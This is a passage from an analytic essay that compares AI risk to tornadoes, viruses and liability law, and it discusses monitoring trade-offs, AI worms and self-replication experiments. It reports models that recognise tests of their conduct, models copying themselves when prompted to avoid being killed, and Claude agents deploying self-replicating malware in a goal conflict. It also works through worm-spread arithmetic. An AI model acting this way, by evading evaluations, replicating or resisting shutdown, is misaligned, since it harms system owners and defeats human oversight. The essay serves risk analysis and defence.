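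The National Weather Service grades these warnings on three measures. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) checked them for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, using data up to 2022.

| Measure | What it counts | Goal | Result since fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of a tornado's path that had a warning in force, averaged over all tornadoes | At least 72% | Missed |
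| Lead time | Minutes between the warning and the tornado's arrival, with zero for unwarned stretches | At least 13 minutes | Missed |
| False alarms | Share of warnings with no tornado | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

A service that barely met these modest goals would give no warning for 28% of the average tornado's path, and 70% of its warnings would be false alarms. The evaluation's figures imply that the average lead time since 2017 has been about eight minutes.

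Average warning lead times can be misleading. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. The people it hit first had no notice, but the official lead time is 2.65 minutes because people further along the path had up to nine. The averages also obscure the fact that the National Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for tornadoes with estimated winds above 135 miles an hour, which cause most of the deaths. Only about 44 of the roughly 1,400 tornadoes reported each year between 2008 and 2022 were that strong.

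When forecasters try to reduce false alarms, they can miss more tornadoes. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing warnings. Bewley and colleagues report that false alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes occurred without a warning and lead times became shorter.

Forecasters can say with confidence that the United States will have more than a thousand tornadoes next year, but they can't say on Monday whether one will hit a particular school on Friday. The yearly rate helps a state decide where to pay for shelters, but a head teacher usually gets only a few minutes' notice. Warning times may get longer. *2025 In a Flash*, the yearly report of the government's National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes a new system that helped forecasters alert emergency services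 in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado.

A company that monitors its AI agents for harmful acts faces the same trade-off, often with worse odds. Imagine a monitor that catches 90% of harmful acts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, in a company where one act in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million acts, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones. The share of false alarms is

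9,999 / (9,999 + 90) ≈ 99%

Tornado warnings are quite reliable compared with an AI monitoring system that raises a hundred false alerts for every real one. Staff who have to read all those alerts may well raise the alert threshold, as forecasters did after Joplin, and they will then miss more harmful acts.

### The record for AI

A hazard rate is the number of past events divided by the time or activity in which they occurred, and it helps predict future events only if the future resembles that record. Even tornado counts are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody is sure whether tornadoes have become more frequent or are recorded more often because more people have phones with cameras. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. OpenAI found six more incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to Azhar, and a company that looks harder will probably find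 more even if its agents behave no worse. Outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out to calculate a rate.

Tornado patterns also change over time. Weaver (2026), in *Here's where tornado activity is shifting across the U.S.*, reports an analysis showing that tornadoes are moving to new places and striking in more months of the year. A town that was once rarely hit may now need shelters. But the physics of wind stays the same, so a shelter that can withstand a tornado in Oklahoma will also withstand one in Tennessee.

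An UnHerd article argues that even a superintelligent AI is unlikely to end all human life, because humanity has survived earthquakes, famines, floods, plagues and ice ages. That record shows that people are hard to wipe out by accident. It is weaker evidence about a new kind of threat, partly because no one would be left to record an extinction. A superintelligent AI might also be able to search for survivors, which none of those disasters could do.

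### A trend that broke in 2026

A recent measurement from OpenAI shows how quickly a record in AI can stop being a guide. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its success by its loss on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log P(the piece of text that actually came next)

A model has a low loss when it gives high probabilities to what actually comes next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code.

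Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have expected the next year's progress to take seven years.

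The break has several possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took its measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but points out that the company admits its test sample was small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and once it solved the problem, it saw the gains from two years of research all at once. If that is right, extending the line was the wrong method from the start, and a forecaster would have done better to ask OpenAI's engineers what they were working on, an option meteorologists don't have with tornadoes.

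The loss is also only loosely related to what people can do with a model. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Since February the mismatch seems to have reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) cites a METR note that two general indexes of ability haven't broken their trend as the loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer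 answers.

An earlier break came when models that reason at length before answering became common. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around that time on three of its four measures. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed steady progress throughout. Two forecasters using different measures could therefore have disagreed about whether the pace had changed.

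AI forecasts can still be useful. A hospital doesn't need to know the exact month when cheap AI agents will be able to break into its network if it can assume they will within a few years. But anyone relying on the trend should allow for sudden breaks in it and plan to revise the forecast every few months, whereas a town can usually plan its tornado shelters for the next fifty years.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

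Publishing a tornado forecast doesn't affect the tornado:

P(tornado | forecast published) = P(tornado | forecast kept secret)

People take shelter when a tornado is forecast, but their reaction doesn't affect the tornado. With AI, a forecast can change the probability of what it predicts, because the people who build and misuse AI read forecasts too, and the systems themselves can detect some of the tests that forecasts rely on.

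OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures to help developers slow down together. He proposed that each company adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer replies that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026). Lorica summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. In either case, models would grow more capable while their loss stayed within the limit, so loss would become a less reliable way to forecast their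 capabilities.

Pachocki also acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. A rival who sees OpenAI pulling ahead may speed up, so a forecast of fast progress can help cause that progress. Similarly, if a security agency announces that banks will fix a weakness by next summer, thieves have a reason to attack before then.

Unlike a storm, an AI agent can react to being measured, which can make forecasts of its behavior wrong even if it never sees them. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study that covered 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they are able to do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test of its conduct, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in actual use.

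### Who makes the weather

The main objection to the comparison is that nobody builds a tornado. Calling AI a storm or a tsunami makes it sound inevitable and hides the role of the companies that decide to build it, sell it and connect it to other systems. *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (2023), an essay on the writer Kenan Malik's website, takes its title from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's phrase for blaming machines for human decisions. The essay discusses a man named Reid, whom police arrested because of a false match by facial recognition software. People had written the software, accepted the match without question and told a judge that it came from a "credible source". The essay also objects to saying that AI will "eliminate jobs", because governments and companies make those decisions.

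Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry may well benefit from seeming to handle a force of nature, but that doesn't settle how dangerous its products are.

Floods and wildfires often have human causes, but people still manage them as hazards. In November 2018, a worn hook on a power line failed in northern California and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around Paradise. Emergency crews responded as they would have to a fire started by lightning. Investigators later traced the fire to the line's owner, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Residents needed escape routes and the company needed to replace its worn hooks, and neither was a reason to neglect the other.

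The reply justifies preparing for AI as people prepare for disasters, but the choice of disaster still matters. Comparing AI to a tsunami implies that nobody could have prevented the harm. A flood below a badly kept dam is a better comparison because it leads people to ask who owns the dam and when someone last inspected it. The difference also matters in court, where a defendant may try to excuse a disaster as an act of God.

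### Harm from complex systems

A tornado needs warm, moist air near the ground, colder air above and winds that change with height. The destruction comes from how these conditions interact, since none of them is dangerous alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents in technology in a similar way in 1984. He argued that when many parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and one failure quickly leads to the next, serious accidents will occasionally happen even if each part is well made.

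The stock market crash of May 6, 2010 is a good example of software causing harm without having harm as a goal. A trading program began selling a very large number of futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume but not price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most of the programs were doing what their owners had designed them to do.

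This keeps what is useful in the tornado comparison, since it explains harm without anybody's intent, but it also identifies parts that engineers can change. They can add pauses, slow the connections between programs or limit how many systems one agent can reach. It also shows why testing one agent at a time isn't enough. Among 1,200 agents there are

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

pairs that could affect each other, before counting larger groups.

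The analyst Anusar Farooqui, whom Azhar quotes, applies this kind of thinking to what he calls societies of agents. Agents can leave notes and tools for later agents, so the group may grow more capable even if nobody improves the model. Farooqui concludes that nobody can control such a group through the model alone, and he calls the process unbounded. Azhar partly disagrees. He thinks the group is one AI running as many instances rather than a society, and so far he has seen powerful search and clever recombination but no sign that the process is unbounded.

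Azhar's caution about the word "unbounded" seems right on present evidence, but Farooqui's practical point doesn't depend on that word. If agents have stored stolen passwords or a working attack method in a shared folder, shutting them all down and starting new ones solves little until the company also clears the folder. A weather service has no equivalent task, since one tornado leaves nothing behind that would help the next.

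### Ending, multiplying and responding to defences

A tornado ends by itself, usually within minutes, when the storm no longer feeds it, so people in a cellar only have to wait. Waiting doesn't help against an AI agent whose owner has told it to keep trying, unless the agent runs out of money for computing.

Tornadoes don't multiply. One weather system in May 2025 produced more than 90 reported tornadoes, none of which created another. A flaw in a widely used model that causes trouble in a hundred companies on the same day resembles such an outbreak. But an agent that starts other agents does multiply, and anyone who expects the problem to pass on its own, as a tornado outbreak does, will wait too long to act.

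The biggest difference between a tornado and an advanced AI is that the AI may adapt to defences. American guidelines for tornado shelters in the most exposed regions call for walls and doors that withstand winds of 250 miles an hour. Engineers can calculate the force on the door, and the wind doesn't adapt if the door holds. An agent that fails to get into a server one way may try another. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 87%. A defence that is adequate against a single attempt can therefore fail against repeated ones, so its builders have to limit the number of attempts as well as strengthen the defence.

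## AI as a virus or other pathogen

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder and harder to contain once it gets out. Unlike a tornado, which ends on its own, a virus can keep spreading, and one infected traveller can start an epidemic on another continent. The comparison implies acting while only a few copies of a dangerous system exist, because measures that would have worked in the first week may be useless by the tenth.

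Barnett's objection to this remark is fair if the virus is only a metaphor. But epidemiologists know fairly precisely which conditions make an infection harder to contain, and engineers can check whether a piece of software meets them.

### Three things that can spread

Someone who says an AI could spread like a virus may mean a running agent, a copied model or a behaviour.

A running agent consists of instructions, notes and passwords, plus access to a model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that small text files of about 50 kilobytes define an agent in OpenClaw and similar programs for running agents. Copying the files takes an instant, but the new copy does nothing until it can send requests to a model, which often runs on a provider's computers. Similarly, a biological virus is little more than genes in a protein coat, and it can reproduce only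 by using the machinery of a cell.

At one byte per weight, a copied model with 26 billion weights fills 26 gigabytes, about half a million times as much as the text files. It also needs a computer with enough memory to run it, but it doesn't depend on any provider.

A behaviour can pass from one model to another without anyone copying either one. Developers do this on purpose in distillation, but it can also happen by accident. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights, so a hidden flaw is more likely to spread this way between closely related models.

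| What spreads | What the new copy needs | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A running agent | Access to a model | The model's provider cuts off access |
| A copied model | A computer that can run it | Someone finds and deletes every copy |
| A behaviour | A model trained on the affected data | Developers clean the data and retrain the model |

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each existing one produces. For software that copies itself, R is the average number of new copies that each copy starts before someone removes it:

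R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days a copy survives

Suppose a copy makes five attempts a day, 4% of them succeed, and an administrator removes the copy after three days. Then

R = 5 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.6

If each copy of an AI starts an average of 0.6 new ones, a hundred copies start about 60, which start about 36, and the outbreak dies out. One escaped copy leads, on average, to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 copies in total, counting itself.

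If defenders instead take ten days to remove each copy, R rises to 2 and each generation is twice as large as the one before. After ten generations, one copy has become 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That takes roughly seven weeks, because a new copy appears on average about five days after its parent. The software is the same in both cases, and only the defenders are slower. Carlsmith's remark is therefore true when R is above 1, but when R is below 1 an escape becomes easier to deal with every week.

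If defenders remove copies after five days on average, R is 1 and the number of copies stays level. They have to remove copies faster than that to end the outbreak.

They can also protect computers in advance. With R at 2, making half the computers immune halves the number of successful attempts and brings R down to 1. In general, the share that needs protection is

1 − 1/R

Measles has an R of about 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity, meaning each case infects that many people on average. Between 92% and 94% of people must therefore be immune to stop sustained spread, which is why health officials try to vaccinate about 95% of children.

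The formula assumes that protection works completely. If a software fix blocks only 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, then when R is 2, defenders have to install it on 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, of computers to bring R down to 1. If the fix blocks less than half of those attempts, R stays above 1 even when every computer has it.

R is an average, so luck matters while there are few copies. Even with an R of 2, the line started by a single escaped copy has about a one in five chance of dying out, because the copy or all of its first descendants may fail to copy themselves. A company whose escaped agent disappeared can't conclude that the next one will too.

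### Containment, detection, quarantine and patching

If advanced AI is like a virus, containment matters most, because an outbreak can't start if no copy escapes. Developers would run risky tests on computers with no route to the internet, guard the model's weights, and find out before release whether the model can copy itself.

Containment sometimes fails even for the most dangerous germs. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, who worked above a laboratory that kept the virus. Parker died. Her mother was the only person who caught the disease from her, and she survived. Health officials had quickly traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts, which they could do because smallpox is easy to recognize and a vaccine already existed.

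Early detection shortens the time a copy survives, and it works best when symptoms appear before the infection spreads. Patients with SARS in 2003 were most infectious once they were visibly ill, so isolating the sick was enough to end the epidemic. People with Covid-19 often infected others before they felt anything. Software that noticeably slows a computer is easier to contain, like SARS, than a copy that runs unobtrusively at night, which is more like Covid-19.

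Quarantine means disconnecting infected computers, or a whole network, so that the infection can't spread to others. It works on any kind of software, but a hospital that disconnects its network also loses access to its records.

Patching software is the closest equivalent to vaccination, and it can be much faster. A vendor can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, though some owners won't install it and makers of cheap devices often don't produce one. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier.

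Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 467* (2026) that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as a kind of white blood cell. A worm called Welchia, released in 2003, is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm and installed Microsoft's fix, but produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. Unlike white blood cells, which belong to the body they protect, defensive agents on the open internet would enter other people's computers. A company could avoid this problem by using such agents only on its own network.

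### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the germs they handle, and in the United States they use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers germs such as salmonella and adds restricted access and special training. At level 3, which covers tuberculosis, air flows into the laboratory and not out of it. At level 4, scientists who study Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets. The level also depends on the planned work, because growing a germ in quantity is riskier than testing a patient's sample for it.

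Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI safety levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used for handling dangerous pathogens. The first level was for systems that pose no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. The second was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. The third was for models that would greatly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Early signs that a model could copy itself were one trigger for the third level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

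In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The company had borrowed the biosafety rule that precautions must be in place before the dangerous material arrives, but the policy no longer guarantees that they will be.

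Even the original version could only partly follow biosafety practice. Scientists usually know which pathogen they will handle and choose the laboratory accordingly, but a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and users may discover more after release. A laboratory that ignores the biosafety rules can lose its government funding, whereas Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and could change them. Developers also sell access to their models to millions of customers, which laboratories don't do with pathogens.

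### From the Morris worm to AI worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The first to cause widespread trouble was released in November 1988 by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. Morris apparently didn't intend any damage, but the worm kept infecting machines that already had a copy, and the extra copies slowed them until they stopped working. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Some administrators protected their machines by disconnecting them, but then couldn't receive the emails that explained how to stop the worm.

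Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a blog post from a consultancy, credits the Morris worm disaster with helping to show that the internet needed security norms and laws. A jury convicted Morris under a computer crime law only a few years old, and the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to later outbreaks.

Later worms spread far more quickly. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. But these worms could only carry out the instructions in their design, as Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* notes, so defenders who understood those instructions knew what to repair.

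### Tests of self-copying

An AI worm might work out for itself how to get into the next computer. The most advanced version would also carry its own model, and researchers have been testing for several years how close AI systems are to being able to do this.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an early claim of success from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that systems running on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, made live copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the demonstration crude because the researchers ran few trials and the task took about 30 steps of a kind that language models do well. The review still accepts that the systems copied their weights and recovered from errors along the way. The Fudan group later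 tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed.

In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute broke self-replication into parts and tested seven leading models on each. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud providers' websites. They were weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access afterwards. No model could do every part, and the institute warned that one that could might still fail to combine them.

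By May 2026 AI systems could carry out the whole sequence against weak defences. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, told models to break into a computer and start a working copy of a model there. The Slop News' *AI can hack computers and clone itself* gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than themselves, because their own weights aren't public. One of the Qwen models did copy itself, in 33% of attempts.

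Palisade's results fall well short of supporting its conclusion, reported in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The researchers had instructed the models to replicate and had planted flaws in the target computers. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says the most powerful models need too much computing power to spread this way, and is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

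The following month, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described a worm that runs on an open-weight model and adapts its approach to each computer it attacks. Fixing one flaw therefore doesn't stop it, and when one copy fails to infect a computer, another may later try a different approach. The worm ran only in an isolated virtual network. It spread slowly there, taking about five days to infect half the devices, according to Gizmodo's *A Fundamentally New Threat*, but the researchers expect that time to shrink as models improve.

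In most of these tests people told the software to spread, so the results are evidence of ability, not inclination. In the Fudan group's later test, though, prompts about survival were enough to make some models copy themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting goals in a shared programming project. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. They did so only to win the dispute, and Claude's own weights stayed on Anthropic's computers, but the result suggests that an agent may launch self-replicating software because it helps with an ordinary task.

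### Anthropic's report of October 2026

A worm that needs a data centre to run its model can spread to few places. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether it could run on household devices instead, such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. They concluded that small models may be only months away from spreading across such devices on their own.

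The report rests on several separate results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the first, in which the researchers themselves set up a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model worked, but very slowly. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes

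1,000 / 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds

or about 43 minutes.

In another test, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. This is an advance over older worms, which couldn't handle devices their authors hadn't prepared for.

The third test covered the whole sequence, in a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in a row. Small error rates add up quickly in a long task, so a model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole sequence only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

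The small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Critics replied that the experiments didn't show self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model on the eight machines, not copying itself. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers had used their own software to launch the agents and had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He thought the experiment was set up to succeed and still didn't demonstrate the headline's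 claim.

The criticism is accurate, and Zhou and Freeman call their own tests simplified. Nobody has shown a small model breaking into real devices, copying itself onto them and continuing from there. But the tests do show that less is missing than before, since models can already install and start other models on unfamiliar machines. Weak passwords on household devices are also a real problem. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes.

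If an AI worm took over two million devices and used each group of 15 to host one copy of the model, it could run about 133,000 copies. 华尔街见闻 reports that together they would have only as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, which an ordinary company could rent. The number of infected devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, the worm would spread from one device to two million in about 21 doublings, or nine weeks.

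Defenders would therefore have much more time than they had with Slammer, but no central computer to switch off. Zhou and Freeman compared such a worm to a slime mould, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). They called their estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

### Amodei's warning about a swarm

A month before that report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents did little damage only because the agents weren't more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

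Amodei wants AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators employee-like access so they can inspect training as well as finished models. This is a form of containment before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed and promised the same access, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

Many security experts doubt Amodei's forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points to the cost. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices almost for free, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. If the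 swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight one, the attackers have to pay for the computers. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complains that Amodei has not shown how the takeover would happen.

Others object to the inference drawn from the July break-in. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also advises OpenAI, told the Associated Press that it was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue (ABC News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). If so, better laboratory precautions might prevent the next escape, but they would not help against a swarm that somebody released on purpose.

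Some experts took the danger more seriously. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to the Associated Press. Although the internet is varied, as Dhamani says, much of it depends on the same few suppliers, just as a country's farms may all grow one variety of potato.

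Halstead and Righetti (2026) report a more modest estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They asked forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop exploits as good as those of elite hackers. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI, the research organization that published the report, says all these figures are highly uncertain. The forecasters also disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

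The survey question was about people using AI to write better worms, which is a smaller step from present attacks than a swarm acting on its own. Amodei's twelve-month forecast runs until September 2027, so it could still come true. But he didn't explain what taking over the internet would involve or how the swarm would pay for its computing, and there are specific reasons to doubt the forecast. Damage on the scale described in the survey seems a better basis for planning, and it is already enough to justify patching old devices and testing models for self-copying before release.

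### Blind mutation and deliberate adaptation

Viruses change through random copying errors, without any knowledge of the vaccines made against them. Most errors have no effect or harm the virus, but the few that help it spread become common. Experts can therefore track a flu virus from month to month and choose next season's vaccine from the strains they see, though they sometimes choose wrongly.

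An AI agent can read an error message, guess what went wrong and try something else within the same minute. It may also find the published description of a fix and look for a way around it. Several agents can divide up the work and, unlike viruses, tell one another what they learned, as the small models did with their notes. R for such a worm may therefore be higher than when a defender measured it last week, because each attempt has become more likely to succeed. In the example above, raising the chance of success from 4% to 8% doubles R.

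Computers copy weights exactly, so an AI worm's weights, unlike a virus's genome, stay the same as it spreads unless someone retrains it. Researchers who capture one copy can therefore learn about all the others. A copy may leave notes that make the next one behave differently, but researchers can read those too.

Selection can still happen without intent. If defenders remove the copies that are easiest to notice, the ones left will be those that happened to be quieter or to keep better notes, much as bacteria that survive an antibiotic go on to multiply.

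A virus uses none of its own resources when its host sneezes, and an infected cell can produce thousands of new particles. An AI worm can use only computers with enough memory for its model, and more capable models fit on fewer computers. These computing requirements limit both how many attempts the worm can make per day and how many computers it can infect. They are probably the best reason to expect the first AI worms to spread less explosively than the Slammer worm did. But the limit is getting weaker, because household devices are gaining computing power and developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models.

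Stopping an outbreak depends on where the model runs. The provider of a hosted model can cut off every copy of an agent that relies on the model, if the provider can tell the agent's requests from those of honest customers. Doctors have no similar way to stop a virus. But an agent that carries open weights, or has stolen the weights of a hosted model, keeps running wherever it has a computer. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that an agent could move to rented hardware or to machines whose owners don't know it is there, and that its developer would then have no way to unplug it.

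An infected computer is easier to cure than an infected person. A technician can erase the machine and restore it from a backup, although this doesn't retrieve anything the worm has already sent elsewhere. Confirming that an outbreak is over is harder with computers. Health officials could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 because the virus lives only in humans, and two years of searching had found no new cases outside the laboratory. A model can sit on a disconnected disk for years and still run just as well when somebody plugs the disk in.

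## Which liability rule each comparison brings

If any of the controls described so far fails, someone has to pay for the damage. Courts extend old rules to new things, so who pays can depend on which comparison they accept.

In 1860 water from a mill owner's new reservoir in Lancashire broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, and no rule clearly covered reservoirs. But a farmer whose cattle strayed had to pay for the crops they ate, even if he had looked after the cattle properly. In *Rylands v Fletcher* the judges treated the water like the cattle, and the mill owner had to pay. If they had compared the flood to a road accident, the neighbour would have had to prove that the mill owner had been careless, and would have lost.

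That case also shows the main choice a court faces, which is whether people must pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or even if they were careful (strict liability).

### Tools: negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and caused the harm by that failure. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, explains that American courts treat a breach of a safety law or an industry standard as strong evidence of negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

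cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

English judges weigh the same things less formally. In the United States a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careful enough.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. But a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may get nothing from the developer under negligence law, because people have a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend that duty to cases where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

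A victim can also sue under product liability law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of defect in American law: defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A drill, for example, may have a cracked casing, no guard over the bit, or a manual that doesn't mention eye protection. The maker is liable for injuries caused by the cracked casing even if the factory was careful. For a design defect, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to proving negligence.

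Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The producer is then liable even if nobody proves it was careless, unless the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The act covers injuries and damage to private property, but not damage to a business's property.

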